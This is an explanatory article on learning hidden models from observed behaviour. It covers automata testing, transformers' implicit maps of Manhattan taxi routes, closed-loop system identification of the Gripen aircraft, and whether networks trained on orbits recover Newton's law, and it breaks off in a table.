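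Kruger and colleagues call a set of tests *k-complete* if it will expose every wrong guess, provided the real machine has at most k more states than the guess. This guarantee applies only if k is large enough. The dud has one state and the lock has eight, so the tester would need k = 7. Any 7-complete set would also have to include all million codes, because a lock with a given code differs from the dud only on sequences that start with that code.

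Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares it with equivalence questions. By the same reasoning as for the timber grader's boards, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of catching a guess that is wrong more than 1% of the time. The dud is wrong on only one code in a million, so a 95% chance of catching it takes about three million random tries, three times as many as trying every code once.

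Kruger and colleagues say that most of the learner's interactions with the system are tests, and they reduce the number of interactions by using knowledge of which inputs cause errors. For example, while two computers are setting up a connection, a network protocol may accept only the messages needed for that step and answer any other with an error. In their experiments, detailed knowledge of this kind made learning orders of magnitude faster, and limited knowledge made it roughly ten times faster.

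The reduction is possible because many protocols stop working after an error. Once a connection has closed, every further message gets another error, so sending more reveals nothing new. In a toy connection protocol, one set of seven tests contains 18 inputs. Stopping each test at its first error leaves 11. If the tester also has a complete and correct description of which sequences cause errors, one test with two inputs is enough.

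Such a description adds information about the device that didn't come from its recorded behaviour. It usually comes from a specification, which may be wrong about the software. A security tester wants to find implementations that accept messages they should reject, but a test that stops just before the forbidden message would miss this fault. When the description may be unreliable, Kruger and colleagues mix the shortened tests with tests that continue until an error appears. This takes more testing but preserves the guarantee.

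Researchers have used this kind of learning on smart cards, network protocols, old business software and the Git version-control system. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) presents software that infers a finite-state model of a protocol implementation, labels the states, and searches the model for violations of general security rules. But according to Kruger and colleagues, learning a complete model of a large real system within a day is often not feasible.

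### Taxi routes and the map they imply

L* can choose which buttons to press, but many learners receive only a fixed record of what happened. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined what neural networks learn from such a record when the hidden machine is Manhattan's street network. Each training sequence gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "southwest". The neural networks were transformers, the type used in most language models, and they learned to predict the next direction.

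The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Because the right continuation depends on both the current intersection and the destination, the machine that generates legal rides has 4,580² + 1 states, or about 21 million. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random walks through the streets. (A third, trained on slightly perturbed shortest routes, did about as badly as the first on the tests below.)

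All of them passed the usual test, since nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal. But two intersections can allow the same next turn and differ further on, just as Idle and Primed have the same lamp. Vafa and colleagues show this weakness of the test with a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

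They therefore compared longer continuations. Their *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. L* likewise treats two matching rows as one state. A perfect model would score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. A separate *distinction* test checks whether the network's continuations differ where they should after routes to different states. The random-walk network found essentially all the distinguishing continuations and the shortest-route network found 20%.

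Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

They then added detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of rides that stayed valid.

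| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

This is an example of distribution shift. A network trained only on shortest routes has almost no examples of a taxi that has left one, while random walks include many detours. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games did much better than one trained on championship games. Their 2025 work extended the question to planetary orbits and lattices.

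Later research found that the fragility in the taxi results came partly from stopping training early. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, 85% of rides stayed valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns, and the compression score was 0.65. A new training objective, in which the network must predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, raised these figures to 95% and 0.71. Another method, which predicts several turns ahead, also reached 95% but had a compression score of only 0.64, so a network can become much better at handling detours without improving on the compression test.

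Recording intermediate steps may also help, as it did for the automata in Altabaa and colleagues' simulation. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that transformers solved simpler state-tracking problems with nearly perfect accuracy when they wrote out their intermediate steps.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) present the most direct challenge to the 2024 interpretation in *World Modeling in Transformers*, for which they examined the internal activity of the random-walk network. They averaged this activity for each intersection, then tried to identify the taxi's position on new rides by finding the closest average. For 99.6% of intersections, this worked at least 90% of the time. From the network's internal state and a legal move, they could also predict the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for intersections they had not used to fit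 the predictor.

The researchers tested whether the network uses these patterns by editing them. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its actual intersection with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the substituted intersection. When they inserted patterns for random intersections instead, the network chose that move only 8% of the time.

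The network's map is therefore largely accurate, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of its illegal turns to losing track of the taxi's position. The patterns for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakens sharply when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Those conditions applied to 0.1% of positions in rides like those used for training, but to 5.4% in the kind of test that produced the strange map. The errors in the 2024 study's control were placed at random, so the control could not rule out a fault that occurs mainly on long, unfinished rides.

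The compression score was misleading in a similar way. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from that test, including 94 that failed it. In every pair, the network's internal activity identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, and the errors came later, during the long continuations. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under the harshest detours, which forced the turn the network rated least likely, rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak position signal may not fully explain the errors.

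Vafa and colleagues were right that the network's behaviour is not equivalent to that of the real streets. But a driver can make the same wrong turns because her map is bad or because she keeps losing her place on a good one, and the turns alone didn't show which problem the network's resembled. For the network trained on shortest routes, the original diagnosis may be closer to the truth. When Beckmann and colleagues tried again to predict the next intersection, this time on that network, they were right only 23.5% of the time.

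## An aircraft or plant that is already under control

An engineer modelling an aircraft often can't choose the inputs freely, because a flight computer is already moving the control surfaces in response to the aircraft's motion. Many chemical plants and heating systems also run under automatic control. In all these systems the inputs depend on the outputs, which can make it impossible to work out from the recorded data what the inputs do.

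System identification deals with *dynamic* systems, which, like the sealed box, have a memory. Their states usually vary continuously, so engineers look for equations instead of a table of states.

### Three seconds of flight

The Gripen is a Swedish fighter aircraft. Its pitch rate, how fast the nose rises or falls, depends on the angles of its elevators, its canards (small wings ahead of the main ones) and the flaps along the front edge of the wing. Lennart Ljung, a control engineer at Linköping University, has long used a record from an early test flight as a teaching example. It contains 180 readings of the pitch rate and of each angle, taken over three seconds at 60 per second.

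Before an experiment, engineers decide which inputs to vary, how to vary them, and what to measure. Once they have the record, they choose a form for the model. Ljung (2013), in *Some Classical and Some New Ideas in System Identification*, starts with a simple one called *ARX*, short for "autoregressive with exogenous input". It makes the next output a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs. With a single input, it is

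y(t+1) = a₁y(t) + a₂y(t−1) + … + b₁u(t) + b₂u(t−1) + … + e(t+1).

Here y is the output, u is the input, and e is the part of the output that the other terms don't explain, such as the effect of a gust of wind. The model uses past readings in place of the aircraft's hidden state. Ljung uses the last three pitch rates and the last two angles of each of the three surfaces, so the model has nine weights.

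The next step is to fit the weights. Ljung chooses the ones that minimise the sum of squared differences between each measured pitch rate and the model's prediction of it. For an ARX model this is ordinary linear regression, which a computer can solve directly. With most other forms, the computer has to search, and it may settle on weights that are only better than their near neighbours. Using the first 90 readings, Ljung gets

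y(t+1) = 1.15y(t) − 0.50y(t−1) + 0.35y(t−2) − 0.54u₁(t) + 0.04u₁(t−1) + 0.15u₂(t) + 0.16u₂(t−1) + 0.16u₃(t) + 0.07u₃(t−1),

where u₁ is the elevator angle, u₂ the flap angle and u₃ the canard angle. The model is unstable. If the surfaces stayed still, a small disturbance would end up growing by a factor of 1.0026 per reading, which is about 17% a second. Ljung notes that instability is a correct property of the aircraft.

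The last step is to validate the model on the 90 readings that the fit didn't use. Fresh data matter because adding weights always improves the fit to the original data, even when the extra weights only reproduce noise. Engineers also check whether the model's errors still vary with the inputs, which would mean it has missed part of the response. If the model fails, they try another form or run another experiment.

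To avoid fitting noise, a suitable inductive bias can work better than keeping the model small. Ljung demonstrates this with 210 readings from a complicated simulated system. A small model, chosen by a standard criterion for model size, scored 79.4% on how well it matched the system's true response to a brief pulse. An ARX model with 65 weights scored 83.6%, because the fitting method favoured weights that change smoothly and fade for older readings. The best score for any size of the standard model was 83.0%, and finding that size required knowing the true system.

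### One-step prediction and free simulation

In *one-step prediction*, a model receives every measured output so far and predicts the next one. In *free simulation*, it receives only the inputs and some starting values, and uses its own predictions in place of later measurements. Rivals and Personnaz (1995), in *Black-Box Modeling with State-Space Neural Networks*, use a separate network for each, one that takes in measured outputs and one that takes in its own outputs.

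Free simulation is the harder test because errors can accumulate. Suppose a tank is 100 degrees warmer than its surroundings and the difference falls by 1% at each step. A model that repeats the last reading has an error of about 1% when predicting one step ahead. In free simulation, it still predicts a difference of 100 degrees after 50 steps, when the real difference is 60.5. The model also leaves out the tank's heater, which might barely affect its one-step error.

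The right test depends on how the model will be used. One-step prediction may be enough for a controller that receives a new measurement at every step, but a flight simulator has no measurements from a real aircraft to correct its predictions. Ljung's check of the nine-weight model falls between one-step prediction and full simulation, since it predicts five readings ahead, or a twelfth of a second. In *System Identification* (2021), Ljung fits 16 weights to half of the Gripen record and then simulates the whole record.

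The Gripen's instability makes simulation harder still, because a small error in the model's starting values would grow even if its weights were exactly right. In *Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling of Unstable Aircraft Using Flight Test*, Larsson and Enqvist compare five ways of fitting such a model. Four of them correct the model's state with each new measurement. The fifth avoids simulation by solving for the weights together with the state at every reading, and requires successive states to obey the model's equations.

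### Inputs that vary enough

If a pilot holds the elevator at one angle for the whole flight, we can't use the flight record to separate the effect of the current angle from the effect of the previous one. With the angle u fixed at 1, b₁u(t) + b₂u(t−1) always equals b₁ + b₂, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 would fit as well as 0.1 and 0.5. Moving the elevator so that the two angles sometimes differ solves this credit assignment problem.

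The general requirement is *persistent excitation*. An input is persistently exciting of order n if no weighted sum of n successive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is always zero. A constant input has order 1, because subtracting each value from the next always gives zero. A sine wave has order 2, because any value can be calculated from the two before it. A random sequence has no such pattern at any length, so it is persistently exciting of every order. A model that uses more past inputs generally needs an input of higher order.

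When a system has several inputs, each must also vary independently of the others and of the model's other signals. In Larsson and Enqvist's simulated flights, the control law moved the front flaps in full correlation with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Larsson and Enqvist could not separate the two effects, so they removed the flaps' weights from the model.

They kept those weights for data from a real flight. Three of the methods gave estimates of the elevators' effect on pitch that were within 13% of the value in the Gripen's existing aerodynamic model, but their estimates of the flaps' effect were roughly 10 to 16 times the existing value. If the real control law also moved the flaps nearly in step with the angle of attack, that could explain the disagreement. The existing value might also be wrong, and the flaps' effect is small by any of the estimates.

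A rich input also has to be strong enough to show above the disturbances. In *System Identification* (2008), Ljung gives an approximate rule for linear systems: at each frequency, the variance of the estimated response is proportional to

(n/N) × (disturbance power / input power),

where n is the size of the model and N is the number of readings. Doubling the input's power at some frequency therefore halves the variance there, as does doubling the length of the record. Ljung's advice is to concentrate the input's power at frequencies where the model must be accurate and where disturbances are strong.

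### When a controller chooses the inputs

An unstable machine has to stay under control during an experiment, so engineers can't switch the controller off to choose their own inputs. The Gripen depends on its flight-control system because its designers made it unstable in pitch below the speed of sound to improve its performance. According to Larsson and Enqvist, the Wright brothers' first aircraft was also unstable, but disturbances grew slowly enough for the brothers to correct them by hand.

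The difficulty is easiest to see in a plant with one output and one input:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t).

Let y be the deviation from the desired temperature and u the controller's correction. The true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the controller always sets u(t) = −y(t). Substituting this into the equation gives y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) − 0.5y(t) = 0.4y(t). Starting from 10, the deviations are 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64 and so on.

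A model with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 fits this record equally well, as does any other pair with a − b = 0.4. The table compares three such pairs.

| Model | Factor per step with u = −y | Factor per step with u = −0.2y | Next output from y = 10 with u = −y + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.5 (true) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 4.4 |
| a = 1.4, b = 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.0 |

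As long as the original controller runs, all three models predict the next output equally well, so validation on fresh data from that controller would not expose a wrong choice. But engineers often want a model to design a *different* controller, and then the models' predictions differ widely. If the controller changes to u = −0.2y, the second model predicts that deviations will die away much faster than they really do, and the third predicts that they will grow. With no controller, the plant in the third model would be unstable, while the plants in the other two would not.

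More data of the same kind can't help, because the record determines only a − b, not a and b separately. Random disturbances don't help either, because when they change y, the controller changes u to match. Ljung's 2008 lecture gives the general form of this example, and engineers have studied the problem for half a century. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) examined identifiability and accuracy under feedback.

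One way to determine a and b separately is to run the plant with two controllers. The first gives a − b = 0.4 and the second gives a − 0.2b = 0.8, so b is 0.5 and a is 0.9. A controller that reacts one step late, with u(t) = −y(t−1), would also work, because the equation becomes y(t+1) = a·y(t) − b·y(t−1), in which a and b multiply different readings.

Engineers can also leave the controller alone and add a test signal d(t) to its commands. The record then follows

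y(t+1) = (a − b)·y(t) + b·d(t),

and the response to d reveals b. The last column of the table shows the effect of a single test input of 4. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, for a class of models somewhat broader than ARX, a test signal that is persistently exciting of high enough order makes a record taken under feedback informative enough to identify the model. The cost is that the test signal disturbs the plant. In a robot experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), stronger test signals pushed the robot further from its intended path.

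### Noise that reaches the input

Even when a and b are identifiable, feedback can bias their estimates. The controller responds to disturbances and sensor noise, so the input is correlated with them (Sobolic et al., 2018). For example, a thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel on a cold night, so high fuel use can coincide with a cool room. Someone who looked only at that correlation might conclude that burning fuel cools the room.

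An ARX model avoids the crudest version of this mistake because it predicts each output from earlier inputs. But if a cold wind blows all night, earlier fuel use is still correlated with the wind cooling the room now. *Direct* methods, which fit the plant's own inputs and outputs, may therefore also need an accurate model of the disturbances.

*Indirect* methods use a signal from outside the loop, such as the operator's changes to the target temperature. Suppose these changes add r(t) to the controller's command, so that u(t) = −y(t) + r(t). Fitting y(t+1) to y(t) and r(t) gives weights of 0.4 and 0.5. The second weight is b and the first is a − b, so a is 0.9. This calculation requires the engineer to know both the outside signal and the controller (Pelckmans, 2010).

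*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) applies the indirect approach to neural networks. The method greatly reduces the bias because the outside signal is independent of the noise, but its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the right answer only for linear systems. Larsson and Enqvist prefer direct methods for the Gripen because its control system has many modes and would be complicated to include in the calculation.

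### What partial knowledge of the physics adds

*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes that whether a plant's parameters can be identified under feedback also depends on what the engineer already knows about the plant. If a separate experiment had shown that b was 0.5 in the example above, the original record would be enough to determine that a = 0.9.

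A *white-box* model comes entirely from known physics. A *black-box* model, such as an ARX model or most neural networks, is a flexible formula that engineers fit to the data without using the physics of the particular system. *Grey-box* models combine the two. Ljung, in *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, describes a range of grey-box models, from physical equations with a few unknown constants to models that use only a rough idea of the system's structure. One of the kinds that take less effort transforms the measurements before fitting a model to them. For instance, the heat from a simple electric heater is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a linear model may work well with the squared voltage as its input. Ljung's rule is that this kind of modelling should require only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

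Larsson and Enqvist's model of the Gripen uses more physics. They start from Newton's laws for a pitching aircraft, treat the speed and mass as constant during the manoeuvre, and neglect the engine's small effect on pitch. They assume that every relationship is linear except the one between the angle of attack and the turning force on the aircraft, which they model as a curve of straight segments joined at each degree. This leaves 21 numbers to estimate from about 300 readings from a tight turn. With all five fitting methods, the curve bent near 7 degrees, more sharply than in the existing model.

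Each of these numbers has a physical meaning, so engineers can compare it with wind-tunnel measurements. The internal variables of a black-box model usually have no such meaning. Rivals and Personnaz show that a network's internal state can be rescaled or mixed in any reversible way without changing its outputs, as long as its equations are changed to match. Training may produce any of these versions, so the network's variables can't be read as physical quantities, although any version will do if the goal is to reproduce the output. The risk with grey-box models is that a wrong assumption about the physics can distort every number that depends on it.

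### Networks pretrained on simulated systems

Physics can also enter through simulated training data. In *In-Context Learning for System Identification*, Rufolo, Piga and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a stream of randomly generated systems, each with a nonlinear step between two linear filters. To model a new system, they give the transformer a record of that system's inputs and outputs, followed by a new input sequence. The transformer predicts the new outputs without further fitting.

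They tested it on real measurements from three standard benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better), and each row has its own scale. DynoNet and the LSTM are neural networks that engineers train separately for each system.

| Benchmark | Pretrained network | dynoNet | LSTM | ARX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of the same type as the simulations | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0434 |
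| Two water tanks with overflow | 0.429 | 0.421 | 0.452 | 0.697 |
| Coupled electric drives, first record | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| Coupled electric drives, second record | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.179 |

The pretrained network was the most accurate on the type of system it had trained on, and close to the best on the others. It took less than six seconds per benchmark, compared with minutes or hours to train the other networks, although pretraining took more than a day. In these free-simulation tests, the network predicted 100 readings at a time, then used the last of its own predictions as the starting values for the next 100.

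A simulated chemical reactor was much harder. Rufolo and colleagues scaled its output to have a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The network's error was 1.249. They then trained it further on the original family of systems, but with inputs that switched at random between two values, as the reactor's did. This reduced the error to 0.242, so most of the failure came from the difference between the reactor's inputs and those in the original training. When they did the extra training on simulated reactors instead, with the same kind of input, the error fell to 0.115, close to the measurement noise of 0.1. A network trained from scratch on those reactors reached 0.136.

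Jian, Dai and Yu (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Systems In-Context*, applied a similar idea to real electric motors. They pretrained a network on synthetic systems, then trained it a little more on motor data. Given one record of a motor under ordinary feedback control, the network predicts the current needed to follow a new pattern of speeds. The most useful records came from *chirps*, signals that sweep through a wide range of frequencies, as the theory of persistent excitation would suggest.

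Jian and colleagues measured task success by sending the network's predicted current to the motor and comparing the motor's speed with the target. For a motor that was new to the network, the error was 0.45, compared with 0.46 for a controller that used a physical model and 1.91 for feedback control alone. The network's advantage over the physics-based controller was larger when the motor drove a linear slide, which is harder to describe with equations. There, the network's error was 1.13 and the physics-based controller's was 1.70. However, part of the network's skill came from the physical model, because the extra training included currents that the physics-based controller had produced.

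Pretraining doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by feedback. The plants with a = 0.9 and a = 0.5 give the same record under u = −y, so a network that receives only this record must make the same prediction for both when the controller changes to u = −0.2y. That prediction may be closer to the behaviour of whichever kind of plant was more common in its simulations, but telling the two apart would require a test signal or a second controller.

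## Planets whose orbits are predicted without their law

The plants in the last section behaved alike under one controller even though their equations differed. Similarly, a model may predict a planet's orbit almost perfectly without containing the law of gravity behind it. Several laws may fit the recorded motion equally well, or the model may have learned another way to predict it.

### One orbit, two laws

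Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, consider an object circling a fixed centre. The pull on it might follow an inverse-square law, like gravity, or be proportional to distance, like the pull of an ideal spring. They choose units in which both laws give an inward acceleration of 1 at radius 1. An object moving in a circle of radius r at speed v needs an inward acceleration of v²/r. At radius 1 and speed 1, this is also 1, so the object follows the same circle with the same timing under either law. Even an endless, exact recording of this orbit couldn't distinguish the laws, because the object never reaches a radius where they differ. The two laws are behaviourally equivalent as long as this orbit is the only experiment allowed.

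At radius 2, the acceleration is 1/2² = 0.25 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. An experimenter can therefore test which law holds by keeping the object still at radius 2 and letting go. After 0.4 units of time, its radius will be about 1.98 under the inverse-square law and 1.84 under the spring law. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of choosing the wrong law is 24.5% after one release and 0.3% after averaging 16 releases. With the circular orbit, the chance stays at 50% however many recordings the experimenter makes.

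Yuan and Liu also calculate the resources that different releases require. They count one unit for setting up a release, one for reading the radius, and one for each unit of time that passes. The table shows what it takes to reduce the chance of error to 1%.

| Release radius | Time of reading | Gap between predictions | Releases needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 | 1,765.4 |
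| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 | 76.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 | 393.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 | 28.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 | 7.8 |

For an object released at radius 2, taking the reading at time 0.6 instead of 0.2 means the test needs about 50 times fewer releases. But a reading at 0.6 can't distinguish the laws if the release radius is about 1.031, because both then put the object at the same radius at that time, although they predict different motion before it. An extra reading at time 0.3 would distinguish them, but their predictions differ so little there that reaching 1% error would take 22,772 releases.

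Their general result covers any family of candidate laws that is suitably bounded and continuous. A learner with a large enough budget can recover the law to any accuracy if and only if every pair of different laws gives different results in at least one permitted experiment. Recovering the law means estimating the acceleration throughout a chosen region, whatever formula expresses it. If two laws agree in every permitted experiment, no method can guarantee a squared error below a quarter of the squared distance between them. Always answering with the average of the two gives exactly that error.

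Choosing between two known laws takes little data compared with recovering an unknown one. If all that is known is that the rule changes gradually from place to place, the learner has to map it region by region. The data needed then grows as ε^(−(d+4)/2), where d is the number of state and input variables and ε is the squared error. With an instrument that measures the rate of change directly, it grows as ε^(−(d+2)/2). Halving the typical error means quartering ε, so for one variable it multiplies the data needed by 32, or by 8 with the better instrument. For an object moving in a plane, which has two position and two velocity coordinates, the factors are 256 and 64. These are worst cases, and the learner would need far less data if the pull were already known to be some power of the distance.

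Some ambiguities remain whatever motion the experimenter chooses. If a system responded twice as strongly to its input and the sensor were half as sensitive, the readings could be exactly the same. To settle the scale, the experimenter has to point the sensor at something of known size.

Finding an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations is a skill in itself. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 language models explore simulated rooms, most of which had one altered physical law, without telling them to look for it. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back at the next collision. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would both have turned blue if each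 ball flipped between colours. Both stayed red, so the balls were exchanging colours. But the model identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in only 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told it to look for a law and gave it a clue about the room, its rate rose to 28.6%.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

Most orbits are more informative than a circle. The centre of attraction is at the middle of an elliptical orbit under a spring-like pull, but off-centre, at a point called a focus, under an inverse-square pull. A recording of one clearly elongated orbit is therefore enough to rule out one of these two laws. The remaining question is whether a learner with such recordings will find the right one.

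In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 109-million-parameter transformer. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' pull on one another. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word.

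The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a program that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times lower.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well. In the early 17th century he described them as ellipses with the sun at a focus. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravitation,

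F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also accounts for tides and cannonballs. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well for predicting orbits, and that Newton's contribution was ideas that extended to new tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether their network had anything like Newton's law, so they needed a test that used new tasks.

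### The inductive bias probe

Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. It is easiest to follow with a frog that starts on the first of five lily pads in a row and moves left, moves right or stays put. A network trains on sequences of these moves and learns to predict the next one. It never receives the frog's position. The probe then checks whether the network uses that position when it learns something new:

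1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each lily pad.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each with the number of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Train a copy of the network briefly on these examples, then record its answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 random assignments, using a fresh copy of the network each time.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

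"Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second pad, so a network that tracks the frog should always give them the same answer. "Right" and "right, right" end on different pads, whose random labels match only half the time, so the answers should often differ. The probe gives two scores, one for treating the same state alike and one for treating different states differently, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every sequence the same answer would get a perfect first score but fail the second.

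Vafa and colleagues tried five types of network on the lily pads. With five pads, every network predicted legal moves 100% of the time. Their probe scores were high for two or three pads but fell as the row got longer. At five pads, the best network scored 0.78 for the same state and 0.92 for different states, while the transformer had the lowest scores, 0.48 and 0.68.

The networks did worse on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. More than 99% of their preferred moves were legal, but they scored only 0.56 to 0.70 for the same board and 0.61 to 0.80 for different boards. Many different boards allow the same next moves, and all five networks were more likely to confuse two such boards. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still got the legal moves right. Predicting legal moves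 requires only part of the board, and the networks seem to have relied mainly on that part.

Networks with better probe scores generally did better when they learned new tasks based on the board. But the probe failed to detect something useful that a transformer had learned about the Othello board from training on moves. On the probe, an untrained transformer matched the trained one at treating the same board alike (0.71 against 0.70) and beat it at telling different boards apart (0.84 against 0.62). Yet when both learned to judge whether black or white had more discs, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%.

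### Five false laws of gravity

For planets, the hidden state consists of the relative positions, the velocities and the masses. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues replaced the random 0s and 1s with random weighted sums of the state variables. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. If it had generalised from the Newtonian state, it would have given similar answers for situations that the oracle treated as similar.

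They also tested whether the network could predict the force itself. After training on 1% of the forces acting on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions.

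| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. This slightly overstates the evidence, since all five samples came from one network after the same extra training. The formulas better support the conclusion that no simple law describes the network's predictions.

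A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, just as heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. But the force on the planet does depend on its mass. This complicates the test, because the size of the force can't be worked out from positions alone, and training on positions does little to make a network represent the planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for the missing masses by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. Within one system the masses are fixed, so force times r² is constant, and a learner with the right law could work out every other force from one known force. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses, and the search still returned a false law, with force proportional to m₁/e^r. In the test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so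 that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. Missing masses may therefore account for some of the errors in force magnitude, but they don't explain the whole failure.

Three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on most systems when the researchers gave them ten force magnitudes per orbit and asked for the rest. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

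### Why a shorter memory produced forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network, and made three changes.

Liu and colleagues began by replacing the bins with continuous coordinates. A network that uses bins starts with an unrelated random code for each one, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to predict each bin's position from a weighted sum of the numbers in its code. The best fit had an R² of 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the network's codes, it came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such imprecise positions can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

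Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the past positions during training. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better than continuous coordinates. Liu and colleagues explain that in free simulation, small errors in continuous positions build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away, whereas rounding to a bin corrects some of them. Training on noisy positions teaches the network to recover from its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data.

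These two changes produced accurate orbits but still no precise representation of force. As a third change, Liu and colleagues cut the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to two.

To see why this matters, take the circular orbit at radius 1 and record a position every 0.2 units of time. Suppose the last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). With no force, the planet would carry on in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). In fact it reaches (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.040 closer to the star in the horizontal direction. That shift is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, 1 × 0.2². In general,

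next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions can compute the straight-line part of the motion directly, so it mainly has to learn the acceleration at each place.

With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it. This is less sensitive to noise because errors in individual positions tend to cancel out in the fit, whereas the formula above magnifies them. If each recorded position has an independent error of 0.02, the straight-line part has an error of about 0.045, larger than the 0.040 that the force contributes.

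Liu and colleagues tested for both kinds of solution with *linear probes*, which look for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches some quantity.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's shape and direction |
|---|---|---|
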